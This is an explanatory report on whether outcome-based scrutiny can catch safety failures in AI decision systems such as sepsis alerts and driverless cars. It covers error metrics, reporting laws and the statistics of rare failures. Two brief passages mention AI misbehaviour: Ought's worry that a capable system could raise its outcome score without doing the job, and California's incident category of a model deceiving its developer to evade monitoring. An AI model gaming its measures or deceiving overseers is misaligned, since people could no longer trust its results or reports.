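# Whether outcome-based scrutiny can catch safety failures in high-stakes AI decision systems

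## What it means to judge an AI system by its outcomes

Outcome-based scrutiny means judging an AI system by the measured results of its decisions, such as how many diagnoses it missed, how many crashes its cars had, or how many people it wrongly refused a benefit. Process-based scrutiny means judging the system by how its makers built it and how it reaches a decision, for instance by examining its training data or code. The choice between them matters most for high-stakes decision systems, meaning software whose output decides or strongly influences a person's treatment, safety, liberty or livelihood.

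The distinction between outcome and process is older than modern AI. Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (2005, first published in 1966) separated the outcome of care (recovery, restored function, survival) from its process (whether the doctor took a proper history, ordered the right tests and operated competently). AI researchers make a similar distinction. In *The spectrum* (2022), the AI research organisation Ought pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought was writing about how to train AI systems. Developers can reward final results or supervise the steps, and Ought expected most systems to fall somewhere in between.

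The line between process and outcome is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Donabedian described care as a chain in which each end is a means to the next. For example, a hospital alert prompts a nurse to look at the patient sooner, antibiotics start earlier, and the patient lives. Anyone judging by outcomes has to say which link they measured, and many studies of medical AI measure only the first, whether the software's output was correct. That can mislead, because a software error may not reach the patient. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Reviewers judged the model's recommendation actively harmful in 115 visits. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes and 48 did not.

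Regulators practise outcome-based scrutiny when they require an end and let the firm choose the means. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 National Academies report for US regulators, classifies safety rules by whether they require a means or an end. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same performance test as any other brakes. Courts apply a broader version through liability. The firm has a duty to avoid a harm, by whatever means, and answers for it afterwards if it occurs. One of Coglianese's examples of such a duty is "Avoid a transportation accident". Developers measure results on their own test sites, and hospitals can repeat the measurement on their own patients. Insurers have reason to look at outcomes both because they want value for the care they pay for (*The year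 of transparency*, an article on Dutch cardiac care) and because they run their own decision systems to sort claims.

### One alert, ten thousand patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many hospitals therefore run software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a hospital uses such an alert on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom turn out to have sepsis.

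| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All patients | Average predicted risk | Sepsis cases predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 120 | 392 | 512 | 16% | 82 |
| No alert | 80 | 9,408 | 9,488 | 0.6% | 57 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 1.4% | 139 |

The hospital is imaginary, but its rates of missed cases and false alarms match those that Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The study covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which used the second version of a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software.

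Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert catches, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The other 80 are false negatives. The alert also goes off for 392 of the 9,800 patients without sepsis. These false alarms are 4% of that group, which makes the specificity 96%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 120 of 512, or 23%, so about three in four alerts are false.

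An alert with 96% specificity can be wrong three times out of four because the base rate, the share of all patients who have the condition, is only 2%. There are so many more healthy patients than sick ones that false alerts from 4% of the healthy group outnumber the true alerts. If the same alert, with the same sensitivity and specificity, ran in a hospital where 7% of patients had sepsis, it would produce 420 true alerts and 372 false ones, and its predictive value would rise to 53%. But at Oregon Health & Science University, where 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis, Wong and colleagues found a predictive value of just 26%, because specificity was also lower there. The low base rate also makes overall accuracy nearly useless. The alert in the table is right about 95% of patients, while software that never fired would be right about 98%.

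A model's predictive value also depends on what is counted. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that its predictive value at MetroHealth was 20% when they counted each hospital stay once, but 2% for the same patients when they counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours.

Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the table, the model predicted 139 cases and 200 occurred, so the true risk was about 1.4 times the stated one. The alert can still rank patients well, since multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But a doctor who treats at a 20% risk will wait if the model shows 16%, even though the true risk is 23%. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, a Dutch study, found this problem in practice when it tested two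 versions of a model on 440 patients at an outside hospital. There were 1.4 and 1.5 times as many cases as the two versions predicted, although both separated sicker from healthier patients well.

All of these measures depend on a label recording what was later established about each case, and that label can be wrong. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would be labelled "no sepsis", and if the system had also raised no alert, the case would count as a success.

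### Good decisions that end badly

The table counts errors, but some errors result from good decisions. For example, a nurse who responded to one of the 392 false alarms was right to check the patient, who had roughly a one-in-four chance of a deadly condition, even though she found nothing.

People make decisions before they know the outcomes, which depend partly on luck. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives an example from insurance. An AI system sends a routine-looking claim to ordinary handling, and the claim becomes expensive for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The system mishandles another claim, which happens to settle without trouble. If the insurer labels these decisions by how the claims ended, it records the sound decision as an error and the poor one as a success.

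People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even when they agree that they should. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 online participants about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Surgery is a good bet. Even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to survivors, he can expect nearly 14 more years on average with surgery (92% of 15), against 10 without it. When the man's physician chose the operation and it succeeded, participants rated the decision 1.81 on a scale from −3 to 3. When it failed, they rated the identical decision 0.45. Participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the same bias.

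Doctors also judge decisions by their outcomes. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, asked 191 Dutch physicians to judge written cases, and varied only the ending. For a patient with abdominal pain, 84% called the care adequate when they read no ending and 44% when the ending was bad. Good endings also distorted judgment. In a chest pain case included as an example of poor care, 8% of physicians who read no ending called the care adequate, compared with 24% of those who learned that the patient did well. The ending made no difference only in the headache case, which the researchers had picked for its excellent care.

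Outcome evidence is more useful when it covers many cases. A hospital can learn almost nothing about the decision to operate from one death after an operation with 8% mortality, but thirty deaths among a hundred similar patients would be alarming. The patients must be similar because, as Donabedian warned, many things besides care affect outcomes. He also warned that even a clearly bad total does not show where the fault lies.

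### Four kinds of failure

How many cases it takes to see a problem depends on how the system fails, and four kinds of failure behave very differently.

Frequent errors are the easiest to find, such as those made by the first version of Epic's sepsis model. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, earlier research on admitted patients put its sensitivity at 33% and its predictive value at 12%. In the imaginary hospital, it would miss 134 of the 200 patients with sepsis, and anyone who compared alerts with diagnoses would soon notice. But finding an error does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

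Gradual degradation is harder to spot because the system starts out working. The usual cause is drift, a change over time in the patients a model is used on or in how their features relate to the outcome. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time and whose predictive value fell. Suppose the alert in the table loses three percentage points of sensitivity a year. Among 200 patients, it would miss six more after the first year, which is well within chance variation, and thirty more after five years.

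An average can also hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose ten of the 200 septic patients take a drug that masks fever, and the alert catches one of them instead of six. Overall sensitivity falls only from 60% to 57.5%, which could be mistaken for random variation, but the alert is nearly useless for those ten patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a real and much larger case, in which an algorithm used spending on care as a proxy for medical need and so systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Wong and colleagues checked Epic's second version by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major disparity beyond what differences in the base rate would explain. But the groups in such checks quickly become too small to measure reliably. At MetroHealth, the category for races other than Asian, Black and White contained seven people with sepsis. With seven patients,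 the difference between 60% and 30% sensitivity is about two people.

Rare catastrophic errors can also do severe, sometimes widespread, damage. For example, a faulty update might silence the sepsis alert for a weekend at all 731 hospitals that, by Epic's count, use the second version. Years of good sensitivity figures would not reveal that risk. Coglianese and Crum cite the self-driving car that struck and killed a woman crossing an Arizona street at night in 2018. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object. The National Academies report concludes that incident data seldom reveal changes in the risk of such events, and the rarer the failure, the larger the sample needed to detect those changes.

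### Why rely on outcomes, and why hesitate

Outcomes still deserve attention because they are what people care about. A patient with an infection wants to survive it, whatever the model's architecture. Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of medical care. Measuring them also requires no access to the model, which helps when the model is proprietary, as Epic's is. Wong and colleagues needed only its scores and the patients' records to show that the second version beat the first at every site. Philosophers disagree about whether accuracy is enough when nobody can explain how a system works. The computer scientist Aleksander Mądry argues in Quartz's *To regulate AI, lawmakers must define it and that's hard* for regulating what AI systems result in, such as discrimination against a job applicant, rather than what goes into the algorithm. Some evidence suggests that accountability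 for results improves judgment, at least in people. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, reports a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned participants, in which holding forecasters accountable for accuracy made them more accurate.

The doubt about outcome-based scrutiny is that somebody must suffer harm before it can work, and then somebody must notice the harm and trace it to the software. Either step can fail. Donabedian noted that relevant outcomes may take decades to appear. Plaum and colleagues point out that reviewers who examine only cases that ended badly will miss poor care in cases that ended well. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, injury reports about AI devices rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware and the people around it, and they omit the number of uses, which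 is needed to calculate a failure rate. Ought raises a more distant worry that a sufficiently capable system trained to score well on an outcome measure will eventually find ways to raise the score without doing the job.

Outcomes are also easier to judge when a system has a narrow purpose. A hospital can count how often a sepsis alert fails because the alert has only one job. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that performance standards or after-the-fact liability will work well for general-purpose AI, because monitoring and enforcement are difficult. For example, a hospital chatbot might draft discharge letters, answer questions about drug doses, and do other tasks its developer never thought of, and nobody has drawn up a list of the outcomes to count.

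## What the law requires developers and hospitals to monitor and report

Each reporting law lists the events that a developer, operator or hospital must report to a regulator, and sets a deadline for doing so. The list largely determines whether the regulator will hear about problems such as a slow decline in accuracy or a dangerous error that hurt nobody.

### Medical devices in the United States

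The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic AI software. Its rules on adverse event reports, which each describe a single harm or malfunction linked to a product, are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody, if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

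The 30 days run from when the manufacturer learns of information "from any source" that "reasonably suggests" such an event, even without proof, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The manufacturer must then investigate the cause and obtain details missing from the first account. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if FDA has asked for five-day reports on that kind of event.

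Hospitals have narrower duties, which FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out. A hospital that suspects a device contributed to a death must tell both FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to FDA if it does not know who made the device. Each January, it must also send FDA a summary of its reports. It may report malfunctions but does not have to. Physicians' offices are exempt. FDA therefore relies on manufacturers to report most failures, while manufacturers rely on hospitals, which do not have to tell them about a failure unless it involves a death or serious injury.

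Part 803 is better suited to devices that break than to devices that are wrong at a steady rate. It defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If FDA treats the imaginary hospital's sepsis alert as a device, and its maker advertises a sensitivity of 60%, the alert's 80 misses are not malfunctions, because the maker never claimed it would catch more. If one of those 80 patients dies, the death is reportable once someone reasonably suggests that the missing alert contributed to it. But staff might not make that connection, because the patient was already gravely ill and no alert appeared. Drift would be even harder to report, because no single case would reveal it.

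### FDA's questions about real-world performance

FDA has acknowledged that it needs better evidence about AI devices in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it observed that many evaluations rely on past records or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients, staff and data change. It asked developers, hospitals and others which measures they track, how they detect drift, and what prompts them to look more closely. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request imposed no duties, and FDA stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance.

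Device companies replied that the existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the endoscope maker Olympus. All three pointed to quality management rules, which already require manufacturers to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. Olympus added that manufacturers examine device logs. The Health Innovation Alliance, which represents patient advocates and health care providers among others, also favoured existing tools, but its idea of proportionate oversight included mandatory post-market studies for high-risk devices.

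The companies' argument is stronger for faults that users notice than for drift. Doctors will complain if a screen freezes, but they are unlikely to complain about a handful of extra misses in a year. Manufacturers could not detect the change from device logs either, unless hospitals also sent them patients' eventual diagnoses.

The American Hospital Association also wanted FDA to build on the existing framework, but told the agency that its reporting system has categories for malfunction, injury and death and none for risks specific to AI. The association was worried about bias, drift and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to the trade magazine 24x7. It wanted the closest monitoring for the riskiest devices, and warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to manage complex AI systems. It also asked FDA to exempt decision-support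 and administrative software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Part 803 duties do not apply to such software, even when it influences treatment.

FDA's main guidance on AI devices over their whole life, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "not for implementation". The final version is on the B-list of FDA's guidance agenda, the lower of two priority levels. In August 2026 FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, again without proposing policy, with comments due by 19 October. FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

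According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. Each of these could detect a problem before anyone reported an injury. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, thinks FDA may need new legal powers to require them. She also notes that FDA's guidance on other devices has long allowed this trade, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

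### Crashes of automated vehicles

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has a reporting scheme specifically for driving automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, binds the 106 manufacturers and operators that the agency currently names. It covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed together while a human stays fully engaged.

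A company has five calendar days to report a crash on a public road if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes involving these systems by the fifteenth of the following month if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. These rules all apply only if the system was engaged during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

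These triggers require much less judgement than FDA's. A car company has to determine only whether its software was on and whether, for instance, an air bag deployed, not whether the software contributed to an injury. Even an unverified allegation starts the reporting period. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

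In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to expand the order to cover near misses, automated interventions that prevented a crash, and total mileage. NHTSA declined. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reporting near misses and interventions would increase the burden on companies, and that collecting mileage would change the purpose of the scheme, which NHTSA regards as an early warning of defects and not a means of comparing companies. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates. It publishes the crash reports monthly, with redactions, but readers cannot tell from them whether a company with more crashes has more dangerous cars or its cars just drive more.

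The order lasts three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. In May 2026 the agency asked the White House budget office for a new three-year approval of the paperwork, which the office had last approved in March 2023. The transport department's September 2026 strategy creates no new obligations but commits NHTSA to keep overseeing crash reporting, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

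### The EU AI Act

The monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must therefore look for failures, whereas Part 803 only requires a manufacturer to act on what it learns. But Article 72 does not require the provider to calculate any particular error rate or to act at any set threshold.

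Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product law, in the country where the incident happened. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
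- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" can cover a bad recommendation that a doctor or official then follows. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a benefits office, must immediately tell the provider about any serious incident it identifies, and then tell the authorities.

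A breach of fundamental rights can count even if nobody suffers physical harm. For example, a recruitment system might unlawfully mark down women. Such a failure is hard to notice because each applicant sees only her own rejection, and the pattern appears only across many applicants.

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires them to report deaths and injuries. That regulation covers more incidents involving harm to health than the AI Act does, because it includes those that might have led to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, as well as those that did. If faulty software recommends a lethal dose and a pharmacist catches the error, the manufacturer may have to report the incident even though the patient never took the drug.

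The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation's own reporting duties apply in the meantime.

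### Device rules in Great Britain

Great Britain's new post-market surveillance rules for medical devices, including software, took effect on 16 June 2025. They closely resemble the EU's device rules. Manufacturers must monitor a device throughout its life. They must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. As in the EU, serious incidents include those that might have led to serious harm.

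The British and EU device rules also require trend reports. A manufacturer must tell the regulator about a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. For all but the lowest-risk devices, manufacturers must write periodic safety reports that include sales volume and an estimate of the population using the device.

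### Guidance for US hospitals

Part 803 does not require US hospitals to check whether their AI tools still work, though voluntary guidance covers this. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in health care. The two organizations advise hospitals to monitor the quality of AI tools after adopting them, and to monitor tools more closely if they pose more risk to patients. They also encourage hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially, with identifying details removed, so that other hospitals can learn from them. The guidance sets no reporting deadline.

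### Developers of general-purpose models

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by the theft of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident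 reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice suggests limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. If a hospital chatbot gave a wrong drug dose that killed one patient, the death would probably fall outside California's definition, which focuses on catastrophes, but it could be a serious incident in the EU.

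### Harm, near misses and rates

The table compares what companies must report under the main regimes. The EU AI Act row shows the duties for high-risk systems that start in 2027 and 2028.

| Regime | Harm that triggers a report | Events that count without injury or damage | Number of uses required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Death or serious injury | Malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | No |
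| US automated vehicles | Crash with injury or property damage | Striking a pedestrian or cyclist, but no near misses | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No |
| EU and British medical devices | Death or serious deterioration in health | Incident that might have led to either; significant rise in lesser incidents | Sales and estimated users, in periodic reports on most devices |
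| Frontier models in California | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm | Deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | No |

NHTSA's order depends most heavily on physical impact, which makes its reports hard to dispute but leaves out close calls. A driverless taxi that runs a red light and misses a cyclist by a few centimetres generates no report, although the manufacturer must still tell NHTSA if it finds a safety defect. Device rules can cover an equally narrow escape in a hospital, but somebody has to judge what might have happened. That is usually the manufacturer, which has an interest in concluding that the danger was small, so regulators may not learn of the close call.

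Few of these regimes require a denominator, the number of uses, patients or miles needed to calculate a failure rate. The EU and British device rules come closest, because sales and user estimates give at least a rough denominator, and a manufacturer needs some measure of use to test for a rise in frequency.

Even a trend rule works only if someone records the errors. Suppose the sepsis alert fell under the British rules, and its maker recorded every miss that did no lasting harm. If these misses rose from 40 to 70 per 200 septic patients, the increase would be well beyond what chance would explain, and the maker would have to report it if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. If the maker recorded only complaints, its records might not show the increase.

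## Statistical theory of how many cases reveal a rare failure

A rise from 40 missed sepsis cases to 70 is easy to distinguish from chance because the alert misses patients often. A rare failure produces far fewer cases to count. Suppose the alert's software occasionally reads the wrong patient's blood results and so shows a dying patient as low-risk. If a hospital has used the alert for a year without seeing this happen, how much can it conclude from that record?

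### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the software fails in any one case, so the probability that it handles a case without failing is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the probability of a failure in another, the probability that it handles n cases in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians conventionally reject a failure rate if it would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

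(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a sepsis alert reads the wrong results in fewer than 1 case in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. At 10,000 patients a year, that takes three years. If one failure occurs, the hospital needs about 47,000 cases in all.

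*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the software's true failure rate is within the bound.

If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the hospital will see one failure every ten years on average. Its chance of seeing none in a given year is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%, so it would probably have a clean year whether or not the fault exists. Even over ten years, the chance of seeing no failure is 37%. One clean year can rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate.

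### Detecting a change

Hospitals also want to know whether a failure has become more common, perhaps because of an update. Statistical power is the probability that a study or monitor detects a change of a given size if the change is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

Suppose the hospital knows that the alert reads the wrong results in 1 case in 10,000, and wants to detect a doubling of that rate. It watches 90,000 cases, and would expect nine failures at the old rate. Counts of rare, independent events vary by chance according to the Poisson distribution, so when nine are expected, 15 or more occur about 4% of the time. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at 15 failures and keep its risk of a false alarm below 5% (a "one-sided 5% level", because it is looking only for an increase). If the rate has doubled, the expected number is 18, and the count reaches 15 about 79% of the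 time.

A hospital that checks after only one year is far less likely to detect an increase. It expects one failure at the old rate and needs to see at least four to rule out chance at the same 5% level. If the rate has doubled, the probability of seeing at least four is 14%.

The same calculation for changes of other sizes gives these results, all with power of about 79%:

| Change in the failure rate | Failures expected at the old rate | Cases needed if the old rate is 1 in 10,000 | Years at 10,000 cases a year |
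|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 3 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Doubles | 9 | 90,000 | 9 |
| Rises by half | 30 | 300,000 | 30 |

The number of expected failures in the second column does not depend on how rare the failure is. If the old rate is 1 in 100,000, the hospital still needs nine expected failures to detect a doubling, which would take 900,000 cases, or 90 years of data.

These figures are also optimistic, because they require the hospital to know the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from its own records, it needs about 180,000 cases before the change and as many after it.

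### Very high reliability

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight software by running it and waiting for failures. They reasoned that software can be given a failure rate even though it does not wear out, because its faults are present from the start but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably.

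A typical requirement for safety-critical flight software is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once every ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy would therefore take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

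Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the frequent bugs appear first and the rare ones take much longer to find. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and projected how fast their failure rates would fall as programmers removed bugs. For the first program, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

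Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. Some medical software is somewhat similar because a developer can run it on stored cases much faster than patients arrive. But somebody has to determine the right answer for every test case, which often takes longer than running the software.

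Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no previous opinion should expect of a program that has run for some time without failing. If it has run for t₀ hours, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and only a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even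 chance of a million failure-free hours must already believe the program has that chance before the test begins.

Some systems do need such extreme reliability. Critical systems in airliners are usually required to have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and the overall risk is higher because each aircraft has many critical systems.

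Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the wider system so that nobody has to rely on software to this extent. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed more safety than that had to add separate safeguards. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough to support a claim at that limit, which is a large but feasible amount of testing. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also thinks the pessimism can go too far. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

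### The miles a driverless car would need

The best-known version of the argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as people, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing three by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

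That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need about 13 billion miles of driving to show it, according to the power calculation used for the sepsis alert. The cars would have about 115 fatal crashes over that distance. Kalra and Paddock estimated that different claims about deaths and injuries would require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale. Waymo's cars had driven just over 20 million miles by 2020, although commercial robotaxis have since driven much further.

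Fatal crashes are the outcome people care about most, but they are rarer than non-fatal crashes, so assessing their risk takes more miles of driving.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only a car's record on the road. Bayesian statistics can also include what else an assessor knows about the car. The assessor begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and revises it as the car drives more miles.

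A full prior is difficult to specify because it requires a judgment about how likely every possible failure rate is. An assessor might have grounds to be 90% confident that a car meets its design goal, but no idea how high its failure rate is likely to be if it does not. Many textbook priors fill that gap with a mathematically convenient curve, which can determine the answer when there are few or no failures but hardly matters when there is plenty of data.

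In conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to driverless cars, the assessor has to specify only the part of the prior that she can defend. In their main example, a company has tried to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded. She wants to be 95% confident of the much weaker claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

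Infinitely many priors fit her 90% belief. The method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after the test. If the car has had no fatal crash, that worst case has only two possible rates:

- With 90% probability, the car only just meets the goal. A better car would be slightly more likely to have a clean record, so the record would count for more.
- With 10% probability, the car is only just worse than a human driver. A terrible car would soon have had a fatal crash, whereas a slightly inferior one could easily have avoided one by luck.

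The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safer car. Since 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, the evidence has to multiply her odds by 2.1. A record of 69 million miles without a death is enough, because it is 2.1 times as likely for a car at the goal (99%) as for one at the human rate (47%).

The prior reduces the required driving by three-quarters, but a sceptical prior requires more driving than the rule of three. The table also gives the equivalent figures for a hospital that wants to show that an alert's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, when its designers aimed for 1 in a million.

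| Starting point | Car: miles without a death | Alert: cases without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, no prior | 275 million | 30,000 |
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 10% confident that the goal is met | 476 million | 52,000 |

With this method, this assessor cannot conclude that the car is better than its design goal, however long it drives without failure, because her stated belief gave her no reason to think so.

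Its usefulness also depends on where the 90% comes from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests several sources. Many driverless cars have a simple backup system that can bring them to a safe stop. If this backup does not rely on machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. The assessor can then ask what share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Successful simulations could raise her confidence further.

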